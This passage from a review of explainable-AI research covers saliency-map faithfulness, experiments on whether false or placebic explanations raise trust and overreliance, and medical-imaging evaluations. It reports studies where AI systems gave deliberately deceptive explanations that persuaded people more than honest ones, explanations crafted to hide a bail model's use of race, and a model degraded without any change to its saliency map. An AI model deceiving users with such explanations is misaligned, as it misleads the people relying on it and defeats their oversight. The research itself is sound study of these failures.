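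The husky result shows that people can use a map that is faithful but implausible. Someone asked to approve the classifier might have dismissed a map that highlighted snow, but participants had to predict the classifier's next answer, which gave them a reason to learn from the map. Maps made from the photograph alone didn't produce this gain, so the benefit came from information about the network. The results are too weak to support Colin and colleagues' further suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group did a few points worse on two tasks and slightly better on the third, and the researchers don't show that these differences were significant.

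They suggest that the fox task was different because the two classes look alike in the regions that the maps highlight. Knowing that a network uses the ears doesn't help much without knowing which features of the ears it uses. Greater similarity between the highlighted regions was strongly associated with less help from the maps. Faithfulness, measured by deleting the highest-scoring pixels, predicted usefulness poorly and, if anything, had a slightly negative relation to it. Occlusion tests like this one have their own problems, so the result doesn't mean that faithful maps are less useful. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Alqaraawi and others had similarly found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

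### Making human judgement informative

Prediction tasks are more informative than ratings because people's answers can be checked against the network's output. If people who studied the maps predict that output better than people who studied maps made without the network, then the maps gave them usable information about it. Failure is harder to interpret, since the map may be faithful but too complicated to read, or may show which parts of the image the network uses without showing what it detects there. Success doesn't prove that the whole map is faithful, because a map could lead people to one useful clue and be wrong about everything else.

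Researchers could use a blind version of the parameter randomization test to measure whether viewers can recognize an unfaithful map. Participants would see two maps of the same photograph, one from the trained network and one from a network with random weights, and choose which came from the trained one. Researchers would have to hide the predicted labels, because people relied heavily on them in the dog-breed study. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers out of 100, and a single viewer would need about 60 to be reasonably distinguishable from chance. If only the output layer were randomized, the two guided backpropagation maps would look almost the same, and people should do little better than guessing.

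A side-by-side comparison makes the task easier than it is in practice. Chu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with LIME in which people picked the better of two models with 90 per cent accuracy, but a user normally has one model and one map. Researchers should therefore also show single maps, half of them from random networks, and record how often people accept each kind. Suppose viewers accept 90 per cent of the maps from trained networks and 85 per cent of those from random ones. The five-point difference means that they can barely tell the two apart, which would not be clear from the 90 per cent rate alone. Reporting both rates also avoids the problem in the label-checking experiment, where a tendency to say no could raise a group's score.

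Participants would need practice with feedback, and the final test should use networks and photographs they haven't seen. Otherwise they might learn a superficial cue, for example that maps from one particular random network are grainier. Even with new networks and photographs, success would only show that people can recognize maps from networks with random weights, not that they can spot a shortcut in a trained network, such as the hospital tag.

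## Do explanations raise trust even when they are wrong?

An unfaithful explanation does little harm if people ignore it. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, workers who were shown random blobs as explanations rated them fairly highly, but guessed ages about as accurately as everyone else. A false explanation can do harm by persuading someone to adopt a bad model or accept a wrong answer.

Experiments on whether wrong explanations raise trust have produced conflicting results, partly because of how they were designed. Some measured what people said about a system, and others measured what people did. Many compared an explanation with no explanation, which can show that explanations persuade people but not whether accurate ones persuade more than inaccurate ones. A "wrong" explanation can also mean either one that misdescribes the model or one that accurately describes how the model reached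 a wrong answer.

### Trust, agreement and overreliance

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. Agreement is how often their final answer matches the model's. Overreliance is how often they accept the model's answer when it is wrong. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports experiments that measured both stated trust and how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Trust depended on both the accuracy the researchers claimed for the model and the accuracy people saw for themselves. The experiments didn't involve explanations, but they show that an experiment on explanations has to hold both claimed and observed accuracy constant.

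Write a for the model's accuracy, r for the share of its right answers that people accept, and o for overreliance. Then

agreement = a·r + (1 − a)·o

On a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so

people's accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and an explanation makes people more willing to accept whatever it says:

| | Right answers accepted | Overreliance | Agreement | People's accuracy |
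|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 40% | 80% | 84% |
| Explanation | 95% | 60% | 88% | 84% |

Overreliance has risen by 20 points, but accuracy hasn't changed. The model is right four times as often as it is wrong, so a 5-point gain in accuracy when it is right offsets a 20-point loss when it is wrong. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect, while agreement alone wouldn't show whether the effect was good or bad.

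### Reasons without information

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but no information about the decision. The idea comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, who tested it on 120 people at a university photocopier in New York. Just before each person put money in the machine, an experimenter asked to go first with 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a placebic reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more. The shares who agreed were:

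| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

They interpret this to mean that people follow a script for small favours, agreeing if they are given any reason, but pay attention to what the reason says when the favour is big.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. In the small-favour groups, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with the placebic one. Langer and colleagues got a significant result by comparing the no-reason group with the other two groups combined. Fisher's exact test on the no-reason and placebic groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.08. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses.

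*mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistics blog post, counts more than 1,500 citations of the photocopier study and says many of them are uncritical. It cites a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), which also sent experimenters to copying machines. In the first of Folkes's four studies, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, which is hard to reconcile with a script that accepts any reason.

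*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports the same comparison with a diet app. Thirty people, all with an IT background, used the app to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app turned age, weight and height into calorie needs, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

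Two people in the no-explanation group agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the real-explanation group. Nobody in the no-explanation group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Eiband and colleagues suggest that placebic explanations may produce about as much stated trust as real ones.

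But the placebic text also included a promise that people would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the form of an explanation. Their choice also showed agreement with the app rather than overreliance on it, since a salad is a reasonable lunch for someone on a diet. And because the app was a mock-up, even the real explanations described calculations that no algorithm had carried out. The experiment therefore varied how much information the explanations contained, but not whether they were true.

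Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a group that receives placebic explanations, so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. The random maps in the age-guessing experiment served much the same purpose.

A false explanation can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Some participants saw plausible but unfaithful ("bogus") explanations of the AI's prediction. Fewer of them followed the AI than in the group without explanations, and participants overall tended to go with their own intuition. People may easily dismiss an AI's explanation when they already have an opinion about a song.

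### One biased model, three explanations

The diet app's explanations accompanied a harmless recommendation, but *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) used explanations to make an objectionable model look acceptable. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. Sixteen claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the rest claimed some familiarity. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and most wanted it to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

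Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender, which the students had not wanted, and ignored the two features that they had wanted. The model was correct for 83 per cent of the defendants in the test data. They also generated three explanations, each a set of rules that imitated the model's predictions. An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the model.

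Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
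| Explanation with none of the four | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so one or two of them may account for the gap between 70 and 88 per cent. The gap between the two groups that saw race and gender and the two that didn't is much too large to explain that way. The students' written reasons were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared. All of them had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

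An explanation can leave out race and still match about 98 per cent of the predictions because other features carry much the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and the model predicts "risky" whenever x₂ is zero or more. The explanation "risky whenever x₁ is zero or more" agrees with the model every time, so its fidelity is perfect. But it leaves out x₂, which might be the feature that nobody should use. High fidelity, measured as agreement with the model's predictions, is therefore not enough to make an explanation faithful.

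The experiment held the model constant and varied the content of the explanation. It measured stated trust, and the decision was hypothetical. The explanation with all four features was partly false, because it listed two that the model didn't use. Yet the students who saw it rejected the model as firmly as those who saw the real rules. They were judging whether they approved of the listed features, and they had no way to check whether the list was accurate. Every student saw either an explanation or the model itself, so we can't tell from the results whether explanations raise trust above what people would feel without one.

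The other six students used a tool that let them explore different explanations of the model. For example, they could ask how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six would have deployed the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a user who can ask about race directly is much harder to mislead with an explanation that omits it.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

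Unlike a law student's opinion about deployment, each decision that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* had a correct answer to compare it with. They had noticed that in earlier experiments where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI would have done better alone. In one of these, people judged 51.1 per cent of hotel reviews correctly as genuine or deceptive without help and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone judged 87.0 per cent correctly. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand it.

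Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. People decided whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions right. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. One group for each task saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words LIME scored as most important or a phrase one of the researchers had chosen. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

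When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews correctly, more than either the AI or unassisted people (82 per cent). When they also saw the words that supported the AI's answer, they scored 88 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

This small overall effect combined two opposite ones. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. If the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a one-point gain in people's accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong, so overreliance could rise considerably before average accuracy fell.

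People also liked the explanations more than their results justified. Bansal and colleagues designed adaptive explanations, which gave only the case for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the case for both sides when it was not. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of the people who saw the expert-written version found the AI useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The adaptive explanations made people less inclined to agree with the AI when it was unsure. But people still had to find the right answer themselves to benefit, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

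When the AI was wrong, an explanation of its answer raised accuracy by about 5 per cent on book reviews but lowered it on the other two tasks. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and stopped relying on it. Many reported ignoring it.

The experiment varied whether people saw an explanation, who had written it and whether it covered both sides, but it didn't compare true explanations with false ones. The arguments for the LSAT answers did not come from the model, so they were unfaithful to it, yet they still moved people towards its answers. Everyone working on a task saw the same items, so the findings on overreliance come from only eight wrong answers for each kind of review and seven for the LSAT. The book review results suggest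 that a different set of mistakes might have produced a different result.

### Explanations that cost trust

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) compared faithful and unfaithful explanations in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The three classifiers were 97, 76 and 3 per cent accurate. The researchers made the least accurate one by training a copy of the best classifier on reversed labels.

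Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet. Faithful highlights marked the words that mattered most to the classifier, and unfaithful ones marked random words. To check the difference, Papenmeier and colleagues gave the best classifier only the highlighted words. It returned its original label for 98 per cent of the tweets when given the faithful highlights and for 74 per cent when given the random ones.

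They measured stated trust with a questionnaire on a five-point scale. They also counted how often people gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one, as a share of the opportunities to do so. The results from 286 participants were:

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% |
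| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 9% |

Explanations didn't raise stated trust in any of the classifiers, including the one that was nearly always wrong. Both faithful and random highlights lowered trust in the most accurate classifier. For the middle one, random highlights lowered trust significantly, while faithful ones made no difference. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did.

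With the best classifier, people who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than those who saw none, yet they adopted a wrong label six times as often. If this result is reliable, faithful highlights caused more overreliance than random ones. That would make sense, because words that drive the classifier's decision are more likely than random words to look like good evidence for its label. But a classifier with 97 per cent accuracy makes about one mistake in every two sets of 15 tweets, so each person had very few chances to be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that this measure varied a lot and needs further validation.

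Their other findings are also limited, because the participants were fluent in English and could judge the tweets without help, which made the worst classifier's mistakes obvious. Someone with no opinion about the right answer would be easier to fool. Random highlights are also both unfaithful and implausible, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test explanations that look meaningful but misrepresent the model.

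Whether an explanation makes sense to people is easy to confuse with whether it is faithful to the model. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-classification experiment significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. The experiment varied how meaningful the explanations were, but a faithful map of a network that relies on odd features could look just as meaningless. People may therefore have distrusted the random highlights because they looked strange, and we can't assume that they would also have distrusted a false explanation that looked sensible.

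### Mistakes that cross a wall

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, disagree with the view that people accept explained answers because human thinking is inherently biased. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simplified version of their framework, where checking always finds the right answer, it pays to check if

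p × v > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, v is the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a right answer is worth 30 cents, checking is worthwhile only when the effort costs less than 6 cents. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes c small enough. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had no reason to bother.

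They tested this in five studies with a total of 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In the first study, the explanation reduced overreliance on hard mazes (50 by 50 cells) but made no difference on easy (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect, but they expected it to appear on the medium mazes too.

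The next two studies varied how hard the explanation was to use. In the hardest version, people had to trace a written list of directions ("left, up, right, up") on the maze. In the easiest, the highlighting changed colour where the path crossed a wall. The easier the explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. In the fourth study, overreliance fell when a correct answer earned more money. In the fifth, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

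Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to reduce overreliance by making people think before they saw the AI's explanation, for instance by making them wait. Overreliance fell, but people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge the quality of decisions by stated trust.

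The maze studies varied whether an explanation was present and how easily people could check it, but they never paired a wrong suggestion with a convincing false path, or a right one with a path through a wall. Unlike a saliency map, a path through a maze can also prove the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, even if the AI found it in a completely different way. A saliency map that highlights a bird's head doesn't prove that the bird is a junco. The viewer still has to recognize the species, and the map makes that only slightly easier, if at all.

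### Newer tests with optimizers and language models

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, studied Bayesian optimization, a method that searches for good settings by trying some and building a model of the results. They asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg-cooking machine, starting from settings that the AI recommended. Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them. The explanations were bar charts, rules or sentences showing which settings to change, and the rules and sentences also gave target ranges.

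In a study by Chakraborty and colleagues, people cooked 29 per cent of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54 per cent with them. Stated trust, summed over 19 questions, rose from 58.6 to 61.2. The gain was statistically significant but small, about 0.14 points per question on a five-point scale, and was similar for all three explanation formats. The block without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The explanations were also designed to be useful. For example, one gave 32 to 34 degrees as the range for setting the egg's temperature, when the correct value was 34. The study varied the presence and format of explanations, but nobody received a false one. Its result shows that trust can rise because an explanation helps, but the study did not test the effect of a misleading explanation.

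The explanations in *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) were also truthful, but they drew attention to an answer's faults.

The study used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents it has looked up. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one based on relevant sources and one of deliberately limited quality, and chose the one they trusted more. They saw the same pair again with explanations that listed the sources, linked each claim to a source, or named what an answer had left out. For a weak answer, the explanation might be that it could not be traced to any source document.

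Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the explanations and in 165 afterwards. This is a large shift towards well-placed trust, although workers still did not prefer the better answer in 45 per cent of cases. Some chose the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60 per cent of the judgements. They also gave their second judgement right after reading what was wrong with one answer, which made it fairly obvious what the researchers were looking for. Łajewska and Balog varied only the presence and type of explanation, so their experiment shows the effect honest disclosure can have but does not test how people would react to invented sources.

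In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined that they were reporters and judged headlines from language models. Some responses came with the model's reasons, and in two of the 11 versions the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation. When people ranked several responses side by side, they trusted the false explanations less than the ordinary ones. When they rated each response separately, trust didn't differ significantly between versions and averaged close to 4 out of 5.

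Sharma and colleagues note that users normally see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to real use. The experiment measured only stated trust. The ordinary explanations may also have been unfaithful, because a language model's account of its reasoning may not match what it computed. The experiment therefore compared deliberately false explanations with explanations of unknown accuracy.

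*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, a preregistered study of misinformation in which 1,192 people made 23,840 judgements. An AI system classified information as true or false, sometimes honestly and sometimes deceptively, with or without an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive classifications alone, and were more persuasive than honest explanations.

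This study varied both whether an explanation was given and whether it was honest, which few of the others did. But its false explanations argued for untrue claims, whereas a saliency map that misrepresents a network may accompany a correct prediction. The result shows that a false explanation can persuade more than a true one, at least when a language model can generate whatever argument sounds best. A saliency method can't tailor its maps in this way, but people can choose the method whose maps look most convincing.

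### When correctness makes a difference

No general rule about explanations and trust fits all of these results. People can react to a false explanation only if there is some sign that it is false, and the experiments differ in how much participants could see.

Seeing a classifier make mistakes can lead people to doubt its explanations. With the tweet classifier that got three or four of every 15 tweets wrong, random highlights lowered the trust people reported, while faithful highlights did not. With the classifier that was almost always right, people reported the same trust for both kinds. Obvious mistakes may also explain why explanations did no harm on the book reviews. People using a system that rarely fails have few occasions to examine its explanations, so they may be least prepared for a false one when the system does make a mistake.

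Trust also depends on whether people can check the answer. They can see that a path through a wall is wrong, and they can use a source to verify a fact. The workers who compared language-model answers often valued sources for factual questions but dismissed them for subjective ones. The law students had nothing to check, because an explanation that leaves out race looks the same whether or not the model uses race. Giving people something to compare can partly make up for this. Side-by-side rankings revealed the false explanations that separate ratings had missed, and the few students who could question the bail model from several angles mostly rejected it.

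Higher stakes seem to make people more careful, but only if the stakes are their own. The placebic reason stopped working at the photocopier when the favour was big, and paying more for correct answers reduced overreliance in the mazes. A bail decision has serious consequences for the defendant, but the law students lost nothing by approving a bad model. Money doesn't always help, though. For the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues offered an extra bonus that nobody could earn by simply following the AI, and on beer reviews explanations still led people to repeat its mistakes.

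The evidence on expertise is weaker, because most of these experiments used crowd workers or students and didn't compare experts with novices. Knowing the subject should help people catch a wrong answer, and some of the workers who judged language-model answers said they had relied on their own knowledge. Such knowledge is less helpful for catching an explanation that misdescribes the model. The law students knew enough to object to race and gender when they saw them, but the same knowledge made the sanitized explanation more convincing, because it contained what they thought a good model should use. Clinicians may be in a similar position when a map highlights the part of a scan they would have examined themselves.

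## What happens when clinicians are shown wrong explanations?

Radiologists can outline a collapsed lung or a patch of pneumonia on an X-ray, and researchers can compare a saliency map with that outline. Radiologists also know far more about the images than the viewers in most other experiments, so they should be more likely to notice a wrong explanation.

### Eight methods, four criteria

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained networks on two public sets of chest X-rays. One set covers pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and comes with exact outlines, and the other covers pneumonia and comes with boxes. They tested eight attribution methods, including XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels. A method could meet four criteria:

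- Localization: the map finds the abnormality better than an "average mask", a single picture that averages the outlines from the training and validation images.
- Random weights: after a full cascade on Inception v3, the map resembles the original less than maps of two different X-rays usually resemble each other.
- Repeatability: two separately trained Inception v3 networks give maps with an SSIM above 0.5.
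- Reproducibility: an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, do the same.

Each cell gives the result for pneumothorax first and for pneumonia second:

| Method | Localization | Random weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
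| Integrated Gradients | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass | fail, fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail, fail | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| XRAI | pass, pass | fail, fail | pass, pass | fail, pass |

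Of the eight saliency methods tested, only XRAI located abnormalities better than the average mask on either dataset. The average mask is the same for every patient and contains nothing about the classifier. Arun and colleagues measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 if every pixel inside the marked area scores higher than every pixel outside it. For pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224 and the average mask scored 0.142, while a U-Net, a network trained to outline abnormalities, scored 0.404. They recommend using a network like the U-Net if doctors want to know where an abnormality is.

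XRAI was also one of the two methods that failed the weight test on both datasets, so a hospital that chose the method with the best localization would have chosen XRAI despite these failures.

Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets and the plain gradient failed on one, the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. Two differences in procedure probably matter. Arun and colleagues judged the methods only on the fully random network, and guided backpropagation depends mostly on the lower layers, which a cascade randomizes last. They also gave each method its own threshold, the average SSIM between maps for 50 random pairs of X-rays. Two patients' gradient maps contain much unrelated noise, so the gradient's threshold was presumably low and hard to fall below. Grad-CAM's smoother maps of two similar-looking chests have more in common, which would have made its test easier to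 pass.

Passing the weight test did not mean that training had made the maps better at finding disease. On the pneumonia images, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients located the abnormality no better with trained weights than with random ones, and the two smoothed methods did better with random weights.

Repeatability and reproducibility can conflict with faithfulness. Two networks may rely on different signs of pneumonia, in which case faithful maps of them would differ. An edge detector would get a perfect score on both criteria because it ignores the network. XRAI had the most repeatable maps in the study, perhaps partly because it responds weakly to the weights. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation, but they consider some stability desirable.

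### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with human experts on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group outlined the same findings, so the comparison allowed for ordinary disagreement between experts.

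Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was still about a quarter lower than the second group's, on average. It did significantly worse than the radiologists on five findings and significantly better on two. The gap was largest for lung lesions, and maps generally did worse on small findings and complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect that coarse resolution is partly responsible. A Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell is about 143 pixels wide.

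The network detected support devices very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the brightest pixel of the saliency map fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time.

Saporta and colleagues point out that such a result can't show whether the map or the network is at fault. They call it a nightmare when the network relies on the right region but the map doesn't reflect this, because a doctor would then reject a good model.

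Localization scores are also an ambiguous measure of whether a map reflects the network. The average mask locates disease fairly well without any information about the network, and a faithful map can score badly because the network relies on a shortcut. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which is used to treat a pneumothorax and may lie mostly outside the outlined area.

Saliency maps' agreement with medical knowledge may also depend on which images researchers use. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye. On the researchers' own images of eyes with glaucoma, most maps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest. On images from other sources, the networks were less accurate and the agreement disappeared.

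Maps of three-dimensional scans can be even worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 maps from a ResNet without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested saliency maps without needing a correct outline for comparison. They altered X-rays slightly and compared the change in the prediction with the change in the map. If a method is faithful, the two should change together. Across seven methods, the highest correlation on chest X-rays was 0.25. They also reduced the area under the ROC curve of a commercial vendor's research prototype by 8.6 per cent without affecting its saliency map, so a doctor who relied on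 the map would have had no warning that the predictions had become worse. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of X-rays identified the altered images less than 44.8 per cent of the time. The researchers designed these alterations to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often maps and predictions fail to change together on ordinary X-rays.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In an experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians use explanations of AI predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, they randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The cases were vignettes, or written descriptions of patients, accompanied by test results and chest X-rays. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, and the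 clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it.

Clinicians first judged two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0 per cent. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. The changes from the first accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
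|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians did 11 points worse with the biased model. Those who saw explanations did about 2 points better with it than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations might therefore have recovered more than half of the loss, but they are unlikely to have recovered all of it.

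The researchers had hoped that explanations would help clinicians reject biased predictions. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives an example of such bias in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have often missed heart failure in women, a model trained on their diagnoses could learn that being female means a lower risk. An explanation could help by exposing this reasoning, but a heat map is poorly suited to the task because it shows where the evidence is, and a patient's sex isn't a single place on an X-ray. A faithful map might highlight ordinary anatomy and give the clinician no reason to question the prediction.

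Whether AI helps overall depends on how many patients the bias affects. With explanations, the gain of 4.4 points and the loss of 9.1 points cancel if the bias affects about 33 per cent of patients. Without explanations, the corresponding gain and loss cancel at about 20 per cent. These figures rest on uncertain averages, and a model that misjudged a fifth of its patients would be unacceptable anyway. Still, testing only a good model, or averaging results over good and bad advice, could make AI support look safer than it is for the patients affected by the bias.

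### The type of explanation

*Care to Explain* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared local explanations, which mark a region of the X-ray, with global ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. The type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of its influence.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes how 220 physicians each read eight chest X-ray cases with suggestions from a simulated assistant that was about as accurate as an expert. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice* reports that 132 of them were radiologists. In Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, Paul Yi, a senior researcher on the study, says that both radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly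 when they saw a local explanation, whether or not the advice was right.

That result should worry developers of saliency maps, which are local explanations. Quick agreement saves time when the AI is right, but it also leaves less time to notice an error. The study used a simulated assistant and compared two forms of explanation, so it doesn't show whether an unfaithful map would have the same effect as a faithful one.

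*Fool Me Once* (2024) considers the correctness of the explanation separately from the correctness of the AI's advice. Explanations improved people's performance when both were correct or both were incorrect, but harmed it when only one was correct. People did worse when correct advice came with an explanation full of errors, and a correct explanation misled them into agreeing with incorrect advice.

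In these results, a bad explanation was useful when it accompanied bad advice, because it gave people a reason to distrust the advice, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks. But a "correct" explanation here means one that gets the medical facts right, and it may still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A saliency method that always highlights the relevant anatomy would therefore be dangerous whenever the model is wrong, because its maps would still look medically correct.

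To isolate the effect of an explanation's faithfulness, researchers would have to change the explanation but keep the prediction the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one such study, in which clinicians chose insulin doses with a model's advice. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled which contribution was assigned to which feature without telling the clinicians. With images, researchers could similarly show the trained network's prediction beside a saliency map from a random network.

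### Six radiologists and 36 lung nodules

An explanation can make people overconfident even if the model bases its prediction on it. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) studied Proto-Caps, a network that predicts whether a lung nodule is malignant. The network first scores attributes that radiologists also use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its margin is. It then matches each attribute to a stored example, called a prototype, and computes its prediction from the closest matches. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a saliency map added afterwards.

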